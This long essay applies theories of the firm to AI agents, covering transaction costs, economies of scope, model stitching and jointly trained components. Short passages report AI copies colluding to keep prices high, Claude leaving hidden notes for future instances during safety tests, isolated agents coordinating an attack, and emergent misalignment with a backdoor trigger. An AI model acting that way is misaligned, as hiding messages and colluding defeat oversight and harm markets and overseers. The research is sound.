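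Copies may also be able to make deals that people can't. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each follows the rule "cooperate only if the other program is identical to this one". Two copies will then cooperate even if they meet only once and no court could punish a breach. Neither gains by switching to another rule, because the other would then not cooperate. Moshe Tennenholtz proved in 2004 that cooperation can be stable in this way even in the prisoner's dilemma, where two self-interested parties betray each other although both would do better by cooperating. A buyer's agent and a supplier's agent could use such a rule to guarantee honest dealing without lawyers, and two suppliers could use it to keep their prices up. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility that a company could sell agents that are good at sustaining high prices among themselves.

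Copies of an AI have already worked together, or tried to, without their owners planning it. During safety tests, Anthropic's Claude tried to leave hidden notes for later instances of itself when it expected to lose its memory. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another in a security evaluation coordinated an attack on another company's systems.

Copies can also make the same mistake without cooperating. For example, a checking service may repeat the preparer's mistake if both run on the same model. Most remedies for these problems concern weights and context, such as using different models and controlling which messages pass between them. A manager can't solve these problems by buying the four services from different suppliers or by bringing them all in-house.

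### Honest misunderstandings

Hodgson (2004), in *Opportunism is not the only reason why firms exist*, argued that contracts would need enforcing even if nobody cheated, provided that people wanted somewhat different things. He traced an instruction through five stages: what the boss intends, what the boss says, what the worker understands, what the worker decides to do, and what happens when the worker does it. The job can go wrong at each of the four steps between them. Opportunism can enter only when the worker decides what to do, and even then the worker may depart from the instruction for other reasons, such as a moral objection.

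A British relative of Hodgson's worked as a personal assistant in America. When she brought her boss a one-page document, the boss told her to "post it", meaning on the company notice board. She took this to mean that she should mail it. The instruction lacked detail and they used the word differently, but neither acted in bad faith.

The steps apply easily to a language model. The user may leave something out of the request, the model may misinterpret a word, or it may interpret the request correctly but make a mistake carrying it out. In the tax example, the furniture maker never asked the document reader for the date the saw entered service. Williamson's general clause would hardly have helped. The document reader would have disclosed anything it recognized as relevant, but it had no way to recognize that the date was relevant.

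Hodgson set aside the extreme case in which both parties have exactly the same aims and know it. He thought they would need very little governance, perhaps only some consultation. Dai imagined this case for copies of one AI system, so here Hodgson's argument supports Dai's view more than it weakens it. But copies with identical aims can still misread each other's messages, and Shah's complicated plan would be no easier to pass on.

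For machine learning, the problem starts before anyone gives an instruction. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield have compared the reward a developer sets for an AI system to an incomplete contract. A developer who trains a robot to carry boxes across a room might reward it for each box that arrives. If somebody later puts a vase in its path, nothing in the reward makes the robot avoid it. A human worker would avoid the vase even if the employment contract didn't mention it, because people fill the gaps in contracts with what they know others expect of them. Developers can't list everything the robot should avoid, for the same reason that companies can't write complete contracts.

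A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about what people expect and would probably go round the vase. The comparison still holds for preferences that are particular to one customer. Annie Liang has modelled AI "clones" that search for a partner on a person's behalf. They can consider an unlimited number of candidates, but each clone is a slightly inaccurate copy of the person it represents. Liang showed that when many characteristics matter, the person does better by meeting just two candidates than by relying on the clones. This is a theoretical result about matching people, and it depends on how the errors build up across characteristics. For a company with many small requirements, it suggests that giving a nearly correct description to a thousand services could be less useful than having a few long conversations.

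Checking the work doesn't remove honest mistakes either, because checkers make mistakes of their own. Hongda Zhong analyses a chain of workers, each of whom may correct an existing error or introduce a new one. The best order depends on each worker's chance of correcting an error divided by the chance of introducing one, and workers with higher scores on this ratio should come later. Suppose half of all draft returns contain an error. One checker corrects 90% of the errors but introduces errors into 30% of the correct returns, for a score of 3. A more cautious checker corrects 60% and introduces errors into 10%, for a score of 6. If the cautious checker goes last, 16% of the returns end up wrong, compared with 25% in the reverse order. So even when both services are honest, the order matters, and somebody has to measure their error rates to find the better one.

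### Defining, counting and paying

Buying would still have some costs if nobody cheated or misunderstood anything. Baldwin (2007), in *Where do transactions come from?*, pointed out that before a sale, the buyer and seller have to define what is being sold, count or measure it, and agree on a payment. She called the costs of this work mundane transaction costs. She thought economists had neglected them because they took for granted where one stage of production ends and the next begins.

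Baldwin's example is a medieval smithy that sells pot hooks to a kitchen. Five people work in the smithy, and each passes material, energy or information to each of the others, which makes 20 links. The kitchen also has five people and 20 links. The only link between the smithy and the kitchen is the finished hook, and both sides know what a pot hook is. A sale at that point needs one definition, one count and one payment. If two of the smiths set up a separate business and sold their work to the other three, 12 of the links inside the smithy would become sales. The smiths would have to define and price each of those transfers, including every blow on the bellows.

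Baldwin concluded that transactions belong at the thin points in a network of tasks, where little has to pass between them, and that this would hold even if every smith could cook and every cook could work iron. At thicker points, the parties have to choose how much of the exchange to put under contract. A company that designs laptops and one that designs disk drives constantly exchange questions and half-finished solutions. They could arrange payment only for finished drives, which is cheap to administer but leaves both open to hold-up, because each design depends on the other. Or they could define and price every exchange of information, which would require constant invoicing. Baldwin thought the best contract was usually somewhere in between, so for her the mundane costs and the costs of opportunism are partly substitutes.

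AI changes the three mundane costs by different amounts. Counting and paying become very cheap, since a provider's computers meter tokens and send the bill. Defining the work doesn't get cheaper in the same way, because a token count measures how much text a model has read and written, while the furniture maker cares whether the return is right. Its calculator needed the email about the saw as well as the one small table that the document reader passed to it. The boundary between the two had looked like one of Baldwin's thin points, and nobody found out that the email had to cross it until the return was wrong.

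Langlois thinks these dull costs are at least as important as asset specificity, and probably far more important, in explaining what firms do themselves. He took the idea from Baldwin and Kim Clark, and added that companies can often replace a cost they pay on every sale with one they pay once. Before the railway reached the American Midwest, merchants traded wheat in sacks, each from a known farmer. Every sack had to be carried on and off barges, and the sack itself cost two to four cents. Grain elevators made it cheaper to store wheat in bulk, but bulk storage mixed farmers' crops together, so a farmer's reputation could no longer guarantee quality. The Chicago exchange then paid to set standard grades and hired inspectors to apply them. After that, merchants could trade paper receipts for wheat they had never seen.

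Setting up the grades was expensive, and worthwhile only because so much wheat passed through Chicago. Similarly, a standard definition of "a correctly extracted invoice" could make sense for a service that reads millions of invoices, but much less sense for a job that one furniture maker needs once.

Langlois gives two other reasons for keeping work inside a firm. One is that a company can't always predict what work it will need. Typing, filing and answering the phone are all standard tasks that it could buy separately, but it doesn't know which one it will need in the next ten minutes, so it hires a secretary by the hour. This reason looks weaker for AI, because a company can call a service at any moment and pay nothing while it is idle.

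The other reason is change. While Henry Ford's company was developing the moving assembly line, it took over much of the production of its own parts, although it would have liked to use outside suppliers. Its engineers kept reinventing how to make the parts, and they would have had to explain each change to suppliers and persuade them to accept it. An honest AI service wouldn't need much persuading, but someone would still have to explain each change to it.

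Langlois supports his claim with historical examples like these and doesn't compare the size of the two kinds of cost. The field studies don't settle the matter either, because the complex parts that companies tended to make themselves would be expensive to define even for a supplier that would never take advantage of anyone.

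## Shared knowledge: why one model may do several jobs better than several models

### Know-how that is expensive to teach

Henry Ford's company would have had to explain each new way of making a part to its suppliers, even if every supplier had been honest. Some economists and management scholars base their theory of the firm on costs like this. They argue that a company keeps an activity in-house because it already has the know-how and teaching it to someone else would cost too much.

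Harold Demsetz gave an early version of this argument in *The Theory of the Firm Revisited* (1988). Nobody can learn everything, so people specialise, and then they need a way to benefit from what others know without learning it themselves. They can buy a finished product or take directions. The furniture maker can buy a saw blade without knowing any metallurgy. But if it uses a lacquer whose recipe has to change with the dampness of each load of timber, it would have to learn a good deal of chemistry to mix the ingredients itself, so it's cheaper to hire a chemist and follow her directions. Demsetz concluded that a firm keeps working on a product until outsiders can use it without knowing how the firm made it.

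Kogut and Zander (1992), in *Knowledge of the Firm, Combinative Capabilities, and the Replication of Technology*, argued that a company's know-how is more than the sum of what its employees know. If it weren't, a company could change its skills by hiring different people. Some of the know-how lies in how people work together, and Kogut and Zander thought firms were better than markets at passing this knowledge on. A joiner who leaves for a competitor takes his skill with him, but the workshop and the buyers keep their routine for agreeing on a new chair.

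Kogut and Zander (1993) later tested part of this in *Knowledge of the Firm and the Evolutionary Theory of the Multinational Corporation*, which studied companies that transferred the ability to manufacture a new product to either a wholly owned subsidiary or another party. The harder the technology was to write down and teach, the more likely the company was to choose the subsidiary. This result fits both their theory and Williamson's, since technology that is hard to write down is also hard to specify in a contract.

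Grant (1996), in *Toward a knowledge-based theory of the firm*, instead located knowledge in individuals and saw the firm mainly as a way of combining what specialists know. The two views have different implications for AI. If know-how belongs to individual specialists, copying a specialist model copies most of it. If it is partly in how a company works, a competitor could rent the same model and still lack that part.

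*Knowledge-Based Approaches to the Theory of the Firm*, a critical reply from 1996, argues that knowledge alone can't explain why firms exist. Without opportunism or a similar incentive problem, it is unclear why the specialists couldn't cooperate under a contract. But the reply accepts that knowledge-based theories may help explain which activities a firm keeps and how it organises them. The choice between one agent and many services is mostly about boundaries, so the objection does little to weaken the knowledge-based argument here.

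Langlois and Foss (1996), in *Capabilities and Governance*, also treated know-how as a complement to Williamson's theory. They criticised Williamson for comparing ways of organising work while holding production costs constant, as if every company could make a part equally well. They traced this assumption to standard price theory, which treats knowledge of how to make something as a blueprint that anyone can read and copy. A file of model weights is close to such a blueprint, though human skills are not.

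### Economies of scope

Activities that use the same know-how may be cheaper to do together, and economists measure such economies of scope with a simple formula. If C(a) is the cost of producing a alone, C(b) the cost of producing b alone, and C(a,b) the cost of producing both together, the degree of economies of scope is

(C(a) + C(b) − C(a,b)) / C(a,b)

In an invented example, a model needs general training in language and reasoning, which costs 80, before it can learn anything specialised. Learning tax work then costs another 10, and so does learning to review contracts. Two specialist models cost 90 each, and one general model that does both jobs costs 80 + 10 + 10 = 100. The formula gives (90 + 90 − 100)/100 = 0.8, so training two specialist models costs 80% more than training one general model.

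The result can also be negative. If the two skills interfere with each other and the developer has to spend another 100 to keep both intact, the general model costs 200 and the formula gives −0.1. The formula should also include running costs. If the original figures are in thousands of dollars and the general model costs two cents more per job because it is larger, the extra running cost cancels the $80,000 saving after four million jobs.

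Economies of scope don't by themselves require one company. David Teece showed this in 1980 with the example of an orchard. Fruit trees need space between them, and sheep can graze there, so raising fruit and sheep on the same land costs less than raising them on separate land. But the fruit grower can lease the grazing to a shepherd and share the saving with him, instead of keeping sheep himself.

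Teece argued, there and in a second article in 1982, that one company has to do both jobs only when it can't easily sell or rent out the shared input. His main example was know-how. Buyers can't judge what know-how is worth until they see it, and once they have seen it they have less reason to pay. Much know-how also consists of a team's habits, so selling it means sending people to teach it. A company with know-how to spare may therefore do better to enter a second business itself.

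Wernerfelt (2021), in *Diversified firms*, gives a related explanation. Some inputs are hard to trade in fractions, because arranging ten small contracts costs more than arranging one large one. If the furniture maker's designer is busy only three days a week, it's easier for the company to start making lamps, which she can also design, than to negotiate the sale of her spare hours to other companies one at a time.

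The general model in the example is much easier to share than a designer. A third company could spend 80 on general training and rent the model to a tax company and a legal company for 40 each. Each would spend 10 on its own specialised training, so the total would still be 100, with three owners instead of one. Even if each rental agreement cost 5 to arrange, the total of 110 would be far below 180. Providers already sell model use by the token, which removes most of Wernerfelt's difficulty with fractions.

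### General models against specialists

Developers don't publish the cost of training the same model with and without a second skill, so the usual evidence comes from comparing a general model with a specialist model on the specialist's task.

The best-known early case is BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion weights that the financial data company Bloomberg trained in 2023 on roughly equal amounts of financial and general text. It beat general models of similar size on financial tasks. Later that year Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared it with GPT-4, OpenAI's general model at the time, and GPT-4 did better on several of the same tasks, including answering questions about company reports. But small models trained for a single job, such as picking out names in financial documents, still beat GPT-4 at that job.

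In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested GPT-4 on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Without changing its weights, they gave it similar questions with worked answers, had it reason step by step, and took the most common answer over several attempts. It got 90.2% right, compared with 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2, a Google model with extra medical training. By 2025 Google was presenting lower cost as the main advantage of its medical models. It reported that a version of MedGemma with 27 billion weights scored 87.7% on the same test, within three points of the much larger general model DeepSeek-R1, at about a tenth of the running cost.

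The clearest case for code is OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). OpenAI adapted its o1 model for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, and engineers wrote a special procedure for producing and choosing solutions. This system finished around the middle of the field. A later general model, o3, reached a gold-medal score on the same problems without that procedure. Some of the difference comes from o3 being newer, but the result still shows how quickly a general model can overtake a specialized one.

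These comparisons help buyers choose a model, but they are weak evidence about economies of scope because developers had usually spent more money on the general models. GPT-4 may have beaten BloombergGPT because training on many subjects helps with finance, or because OpenAI used far more computing power. To separate these effects, a developer would have to spend the same budget on a general model and on a specialised one. Exam questions may also have appeared in the general models' training text, which would inflate their scores.

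The more recent tax results described earlier show a different division of labour. GPT-6, a general model, did badly when it prepared returns unaided, but it wrote a program that got every test return right. If a general model can write a good specialist program cheaply, a company can own the program and call the model only when the tax forms change.

### When practice at one task improves another

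Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful outputs. Economies of scope would be large if this training on one kind of task also made the model better at others.

There is some evidence that training a model on one job can make it better at another. In *Logic-RL* (2025), Tian Xie and colleagues trained a small model on about 5,000 puzzles in which the solver must work out which characters are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. Afterwards the model did better on problems from American mathematics competitions, which look nothing like the puzzles. It had probably learned habits useful for both, such as checking a step before going on.

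In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 models that developers had trained further for reasoning. Most of those that had improved at mathematics showed little benefit in other areas. The researchers then trained one model on mathematics in two ways. The version trained with reinforcement learning improved across different areas, while versions trained to imitate written solutions often lost some of their general abilities.

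The second experiment is more informative than the survey because it kept the starting model and the subject the same. Its result means that whether two tasks help each other depends partly on the training method, so a developer could find no economy of scope between mathematics and coding with one method and find one with another. Neither study tested work like reading invoices, and progress on competition problems may carry over to such work weakly or not at all.

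### Interference and forgetting

Training a model on something new can also make it lose what it knew before. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed this in 1989 with a small network that learned arithmetic. They first taught it sums that included 1, such as 1 + 1 and 1 + 6, and then sums that included 2. As it learned the second set, it forgot the first, which doesn't happen to a child. Each weight in the network contributes to many answers, so adjusting the weights for new sums also changes the network's answers to the old ones. Later researchers called this catastrophic forgetting.

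Mixing old examples with new ones prevents much of this forgetting, and developers train general models in roughly this way. But somebody has to keep the old examples and pay to train on them again. If the furniture maker's tax service gets further training on contracts, its owner should at least retest it on tax returns.

Tasks can also compete when a network learns them together from the start. In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, Trevor Standley and colleagues (2020) trained networks to do several jobs on the same photographs, such as estimating how far away each surface was and labelling the objects. Learning jobs together improved the results for some combinations and worsened them for others. A few networks that each handled a compatible group of jobs could be faster and more accurate than either one network for everything or a separate network for each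 job. This kind of comparison, which accounts for the computing used, is missing for language models. But the networks were tiny by today's standards, and a larger network may have enough capacity for jobs that interfere with each other in a small one.

In Guarraci's example, too, a few medium-sized units did best. However, a firm can often see which of its activities have something in common, while a developer has to find out by training models.

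### Narrow training, broad bad conduct

The most worrying example of transfer is the experiment by Betley and colleagues mentioned earlier, in which a model suggested hiring an assassin. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the reply contains a security flaw that it doesn't mention. Nothing in the examples concerned ethics or AI. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, about a fifth of its answers were clearly bad, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

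Two variations suggest why. When the researchers changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class, the same flawed code no longer had this effect. So the code alone was not enough, and it seems to have mattered that the examples showed somebody secretly harming the person they were supposed to help. In the other variation, the flaws appeared only in examples that contained a trigger phrase. That model behaved badly only when the phrase was present, so a customer who tested it without the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

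The model often still answered normally, and the effect varied between models. The researchers also chose the questions. The problem may be easy to repair, but only if someone notices it. OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that further training on a few hundred harmless examples brought an affected model back to normal.

This is also transfer in training, but a harmful kind. If one model did the furniture maker's tax, payroll and customer letters, a bad set of training examples would damage its work on all three. With three separately adapted copies, the damage would stay in the copy that had the bad training. This is a safety reason to use separate weights even where they cost more. The same transfer also weakens Drexler's case a little, because he relied on testing each service within its own job, and a narrow test would miss behavior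 that shows up elsewhere.

### Know-how in a file

Theories that explain firms by their know-how assume that know-how is hard to move, but a trained model's know-how is easy to copy. In *Organizing Intelligence*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that people with a scarce skill earn more because its supply is fixed, at least for a while, and that copying removes this premium.

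Somebody without a model's weights can sometimes still get much of its know-how through distillation, which means training another model on its output. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own R1 model write about 800,000 answers, most of them with the reasoning written out, and trained smaller open models on them. One of these, a Qwen model from Alibaba with 32 billion weights, got 72.6% right on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek instead trained a Qwen model of the same size directly with reinforcement learning, it got only 47%.

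Kogut and Zander had described the problem this creates for the teacher as a paradox. A company grows by replicating its technology, but whatever makes the technology easier to replicate also makes it easier for others to imitate. They thought companies would respond by continuing to invent. AI companies do that, but they also use contracts. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid customers to use its output to develop competing models. Such a rule is hard to enforce when the output is ordinary text.

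Even if training on tax, law and carpentry together makes a model better at each, the best tax service could be a separate copy of that model that passes narrower jobs to a cheaper distilled model. Strong transfer between subjects favours a single owner only if that owner won't rent the model out.

Some know-how does not transfer when a company copies a model. The furniture maker's accountant knows that the workshop manager writes "running" when a machine has passed its safety check, and no provider's model has that in its weights. It could be in a file of notes, but somebody has to write them. Kogut and Zander's finding about technology that is hard to teach suggests that this sort of knowledge will stay in-house longest.

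### From many specialists to a few broad firms

Even if copying weakens the case for common ownership, firms might still broaden because organising different activities within one firm becomes so cheap. The model of merging and splitting firms mentioned earlier comes from *Capability Accumulation and Conglomeratization in the Information Age* (Chen, Elliott and Koh, 2020; journal version 2023), which was written with internet companies in mind. In the model, firms own scarce capabilities and compete in each market with whichever of them that market values. They can merge, split or acquire capabilities that nobody holds. The economists look for arrangements in which no firm can gain by any of these moves. They derive upper and lower limits on the size of the largest firm, and both limits jump as markets come to value more of the same capabilities. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI could contribute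 to such a jump by making skills in one domain useful in others and by lowering the cost of organising.

A simplified example with 1,000 capabilities shows how a gradual change can have a sudden effect. Each capability can belong to only one firm. Some pairs are worth more together, and a firm will combine a pair if the gain exceeds the cost of managing both. If A is worth combining with B, and B with C, all three end up in one firm, because B can't be split between two.

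Suppose the worthwhile pairs are scattered at random. While organising is expensive, each capability has half a worthwhile partner on average, and the largest connected group contains about a dozen capabilities. If costs fall until the average is one and a half partners, the largest group contains nearly 600. The change happens as the average passes about one, when many chains of partners that would have soon run out join into a single group. Mathematicians have known since around 1960 that random networks behave like this.

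Hoberg and Phillips, in *Scope, Scale, and Concentration*, found that American firms had expanded the range of what they do over some 30 years, mostly by buying other companies and spending on research, and hardly at all by building plants and buying equipment. That fits the idea that they were adding know-how. But the findings don't show a sudden jump, and most of the expansion happened before anybody had AI agents, so they can't confirm the prediction about AI.

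In the example, all three capabilities ended up in one firm because B could be in only one place. If B is a model that anyone can rent, one firm can use A and B while another uses B and C, and the chain never forms. Chen and colleagues' argument depends on capabilities being scarce, and copying undermines that assumption. Customer data, a trusted brand or permission to operate in a regulated industry may still be scarce, in which case they would determine how broad firms become.

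Imas and colleagues get a similar jump without scarce know-how. Their firms differ in how good their members are at the tasks and how well they work together. A firm does badly if it is weak at any task it needs. In their example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Each reaches a combined level of only 1.8 alone, while a firm with equal numbers of both reaches 5. An AI model that scored 4 at both tasks would beat either person alone but lose to the mixed team, if both sides coordinated equally well. Adding more copies of the model wouldn't help, because every copy has the same weaknesses. The same applies to a team of specialised AI models, so a general model has to be good enough at everything to beat the whole team, not just each specialist.

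The size of a firm depends on the other quality, coordination. In the paper's example, a firm's output per member is highest when it has 1.75/(1 − c) − 1 members, where c is its members' average coordination score.

| Coordination score | Best number of members |
|---|---|
| 0.75 (their human specialists) | 6 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 |
| 0.96 | about 43 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Making a firm's members better at their tasks raises output but does not change the firm's best size. Better coordination has little effect on firm size at first, then an enormous one. Once the coordination score passes 1, a single giant AI firm takes over any market with enough demand for its output, while small markets can still support human and mixed firms.

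Imas and colleagues call their formula a little ad hoc and stress that the outcomes aren't forecasts. They expect copies of one model to coordinate unusually well, because copies share the same weights and can hand over their complete working state, but they also cite evidence that today's teams of AI agents coordinate badly. The example also assumes that the benefits of coordination stop at the edge of the firm, which is reasonable for people. But if the furniture maker's agent and its supplier's agent are copies of the same model, they might hand work to each other almost as well as two copies inside one company, provided both owners allowed it.

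## Parts trained together: when a component works only with its partners

Copies of one model may work well together because they share the same weights. Parts with different weights can also learn to work well together if developers train them jointly, but each part may then work badly with other partners. Similarly, a steel die that presses flat sheets into the left front door of one car model is almost useless to a company that makes a different car. Williamson would call the die a specific asset, and a network component trained with others may be one too.

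### Measuring how closely parts fit

For a trained component, the counterpart of asset specificity is its performance with its original partners minus its performance in the best other pairing.

Suppose a tax business prepares returns with a document reader and a calculator that its developers trained together, and 94% come out right. If the business switches to another supplier's reader without retraining the calculator, only 62% come out right, because the calculator was trained to work with the old reader's style of output. The calculator's specificity is this drop of 32 percentage points.

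But the business can also retrain the interface. Suppose a small adapter between the new reader and the calculator costs 3,000 to train and raises the share of correct returns to 88%, while retraining the whole calculator with the new reader costs 20,000 and raises it to 93%. If each wrong return costs 20 to correct, one percentage point is worth 2,000 a year.

| How the business changes readers | One-off cost | Returns right | Yearly loss against the old pair | Total after 1 year | Total after 3 years |
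|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug the new one in | 0 | 62% | 64,000 | 64,000 | 192,000 |
| Train an adapter | 3,000 | 88% | 12,000 | 15,000 | 39,000 |
| Retrain the calculator | 20,000 | 93% | 2,000 | 22,000 | 26,000 |

The adapter is the cheapest choice for one year, but retraining the calculator is better for three. The 32 points therefore greatly overstate how much the business depends on its old reader. Any experiment that swaps parts without retraining the interface overstates dependence in the same way.

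### Dropout and a network cut in two

The idea that trained parts can depend too closely on each other first became prominent as an explanation of why neural networks fail on new examples. A neural network is made of layers of simple units, each computing a number from the numbers in the previous layer. In a network that reads handwriting, one unit might respond to a curved stroke. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) described co-adaptation, in which a unit helps only when several other specific units are present, for example because they correct its mistakes. Co-adapted units can match the training examples almost perfectly and still go wrong on new ones.

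Their remedy, dropout, randomly switches off half of the hidden units (those between input and output) for each training example. A unit can't rely on a partner that is missing half the time, so it has to learn something useful in many combinations. After training, all the units stay on, and the developers halve the units' outgoing weights because twice as many are active.

On a standard test of handwritten digits, the best published result for an ordinary network without extra training tricks was 160 errors. Dropout cut this to about 130, and also leaving out a random fifth of the input pixels cut it to about 110. On a harder set of photographs in 1,000 classes, dropout lowered the error rate from 48.6% to 42.4%. Hinton and colleagues compared dropout to a theory about the role of sex in evolution, which holds that mixing genes in every generation breaks up sets of genes that work only together.

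The lower error rates are indirect evidence of co-adaptation, because dropout could reduce errors in another way. As Hinton and colleagues pointed out, it also amounts to averaging the predictions of a very large number of networks that share weights, and averaging reduces errors whether or not units co-adapt. They also found that units trained with dropout learned simpler patterns that resembled pen strokes. But they didn't move any units to new partners, so their results don't measure how specific the units were to their partners.

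In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues tested whether a network's lower layers work with upper layers they weren't originally trained with. They trained an eight-layer network to sort photographs into 500 classes. They then froze the weights of its lower layers, replaced the upper layers with random ones, and trained the new ones on the same photographs. If the lower layers worked equally well with new partners, the rebuilt network should have done as well as the original.

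Yosinski and colleagues cut a trained network in two, kept the lower layers fixed and retrained the upper layers from scratch. The rebuilt network matched the original when they cut after the first or second layer. It did worse when they cut after layers 3 to 6, especially after layers 4 and 5. Cuts near the top caused almost no drop in performance, because only a layer or two had to be relearned. They concluded that the middle layers had contained "fragile co-adapted features" that the upper layers couldn't relearn alone. When they let the lower layers keep learning too, the rebuilt network matched the original.

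The researchers also moved layers between networks trained on different sets of 500 classes. This could cause a further loss, because features learned for one set may suit another less well. When they split the networks after layers 3 to 5, most of the loss still came from separating layers that had been trained together. After layers 6 and 7, most of it came from the change of task. The same distinction applies to workers. A joiner who can make only chairs is tied to a product, while a joiner who knows only one workshop's routines is tied to an employer. Hold-up mainly concerns the tie to an employer, and comparing only the scores before and after a move doesn't show which tie caused the loss.

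The network was small by today's standards, and there were few runs for each layer because each run took nine and a half days on one graphics processor. Still, the experiment shows that two halves of a network can depend on each other even when the job never changes, and that the loss in performance goes away if both halves can adjust.

### Joining strangers with an adapter

If the halves come from two finished networks, neither needs retraining. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) proposed joining the lower layers of one image network to the upper layers of another with a small trained "stitching" layer. They called the combined convolutional neural networks (CNNs) "Franken-CNNs".

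*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) measures this with a stitching penalty, the error of the joined network minus the error of the network that supplied the upper layers. This penalty is close to the specificity measure, except that the joined network includes a simple adapter.

Joining the lower half of one network to the upper half of another requires an adapter even if the two networks do exactly the same thing, because their units may be in a different order. If unit 7 detects curves in one and corners in the other, the combined network fails, much as an order fails when two companies stock the same screws under different part numbers. A simple adapter can fix the numbering, but it has to be simple because a powerful one could learn the task itself. Bansal and colleagues tested for this by stitching in an untrained lower half,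 and performance dropped sharply.

Specificity was low when the halves came from trained networks. Stitching together halves of networks that started from different random weights added at most about 3 points of error, and stitching together halves of networks trained by quite different methods added at most about 5. A weaker network even improved when its lower layers were replaced with ones trained on more data, so the specificity of its upper layers was negative.

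This seems to conflict with the 2014 result because the upper layers started from different points in the two experiments. Yosinski and colleagues retrained them from random weights, while stitching uses upper layers already trained with their own lower layers. It is probably easier to translate between two trained halves than to train one from scratch against a frozen one. If so, a company with two trained components would face a lower replacement cost than one that had to build a new component around an old one.

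A working stitch doesn't prove that two networks represent things in the same way. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that small image networks could reach high accuracy even when the adapter fed late layers of one into much earlier layers of the other. They suspected that the adapter finds a different input that happens to give similar results. This hardly matters to someone who only wants the joined system to work, but it matters more to an engineer who wants to know what one part passes to the next.

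The early stitching experiments mostly joined networks trained on the same data. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) joined two large vision models, DINOv2, which had learned from images alone, and SigLIP2, which had learned from images paired with text. With a simple classifier on top, DINOv2 got 46.7% right on a difficult image classification task and SigLIP2 got 53.5%. They then used an adapter to feed the output of DINOv2's second layer into the rest of SigLIP2. When they trained the adapter directly on the task, the joined model got only 25.1%. When they first trained the adapter to reproduce SigLIP2's final output and then trained it on the task, the joined model got 51.7%.

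The measured specificity of SigLIP2's upper layers therefore fell from 28.4 points to 1.8, even though only the method of training the adapter had changed. When the two models were joined at layer 22 of 24, the combined model reached 71.8%, far above either original. Some of that gain came from the extra trained layer, but the combination also beat versions in which Mai and colleagues put the same adapter inside a single model, so the two models apparently encoded different information.

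Systems that combine vision with language often connect the two through a small adapter. In LLaVA, for example, the adapter converts the output of a ready-made vision model into input for a language model. Adding a second complete vision model improves the results but doubles the computing for vision. Mai and colleagues had two vision models share their first 14 layers and kept 9 separate, which took 40% extra computing instead of 100% and preserved 84% of the improvement. The experiment compares ways of using existing parts, so it doesn't show how much performance developers give up by keeping vision and language separate instead of training them together from the start.

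### Experts trained apart around one frozen model

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) directly compare joint and separate training of language models in *FlexOlmo*. They wanted organisations that can't share their data, such as hospitals and banks, to contribute to one model. They used a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains several blocks of weights, called experts, and a router chooses which experts process each token. Developers normally train the experts and the router together on all the data.

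In FlexOlmo, every contributor starts from the same model, which Shi and colleagues had trained on public text. The contributor adds a copy of the public block to each layer and trains these copies, which form its expert, on private data while the public blocks stay frozen. Each expert is therefore trained to work with the same public blocks and, indirectly, with every other expert. The contributor also trains the small piece of the router that belongs to its expert. The experts can then be combined without further training.

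Shi and colleagues tested this with public text, mathematics, educational text and computer code. The scores below are averages over 24 tasks.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Best single expert (mathematics) | 42.5 |
| Experts trained separately, without the frozen partner, then combined | 38.8 |
| Experts trained separately beside the frozen partner, then combined | 46.7 |
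| The same, with brief extra training of the router on public text | 47.8 |
| All experts trained jointly, with the same computing power and half the data | 46.3 |
| All experts trained jointly, with twice the computing power and all the data | 51.5 |

Without the frozen partner, the experts diverged, and the combination was worse than the mathematics expert alone. It scored 19.3 on mathematics, against 51.5 with the partner. The shared reference model works like a standard screw thread. The furniture maker could get a slightly better joint with a custom screw, but it can buy standard screws from any supplier.

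The table also gives an estimate of the performance loss from using the standard. Joint training on all the data was 3.7 points better than the best separate version, but it took twice the computing power. With equal computing power, it was 1.5 points worse. So the loss depends on whether the developer is short of data or computing power. It also varies by task. On code, joint training scored 27.0, the code expert alone scored 22.4, and the combined model scored 17.3, so a customer who mostly wanted code would do better with the code expert than with the combined model.

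Replacing a part is easy in this design. Shi and colleagues went from four experts to eight simply by adding four more. When they removed the news expert, the model wrote worse news stories but did about as well as before on other tasks. But every expert still depends on one particular public model, so if somebody released a better one, the contributors would presumably have to train their experts again. Also, one team trained all the experts with one recipe, which is easier than combining the work of companies that may cut corners.

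### Agents that learn together

Whole agents, like layers, can come to work only with the partners they trained with. Suppose two warehouse robots learn by trial and error to pass each other on the left, while another pair learns to pass on the right. Each pair works well together, but a robot from one pair will collide with a robot from the other. Reinforcement learning with a shared reward encourages such private conventions, because any convention that works with the current partner earns the reward.

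*Large Language Models over Networks* (2026) describes a dilemma in training language models to cooperate. An agent trained against a fixed partner learns to act alone, and real cooperation develops only when all the agents train together. But joint training assumes a fixed team, and agents that meet on a network often belong to different owners.

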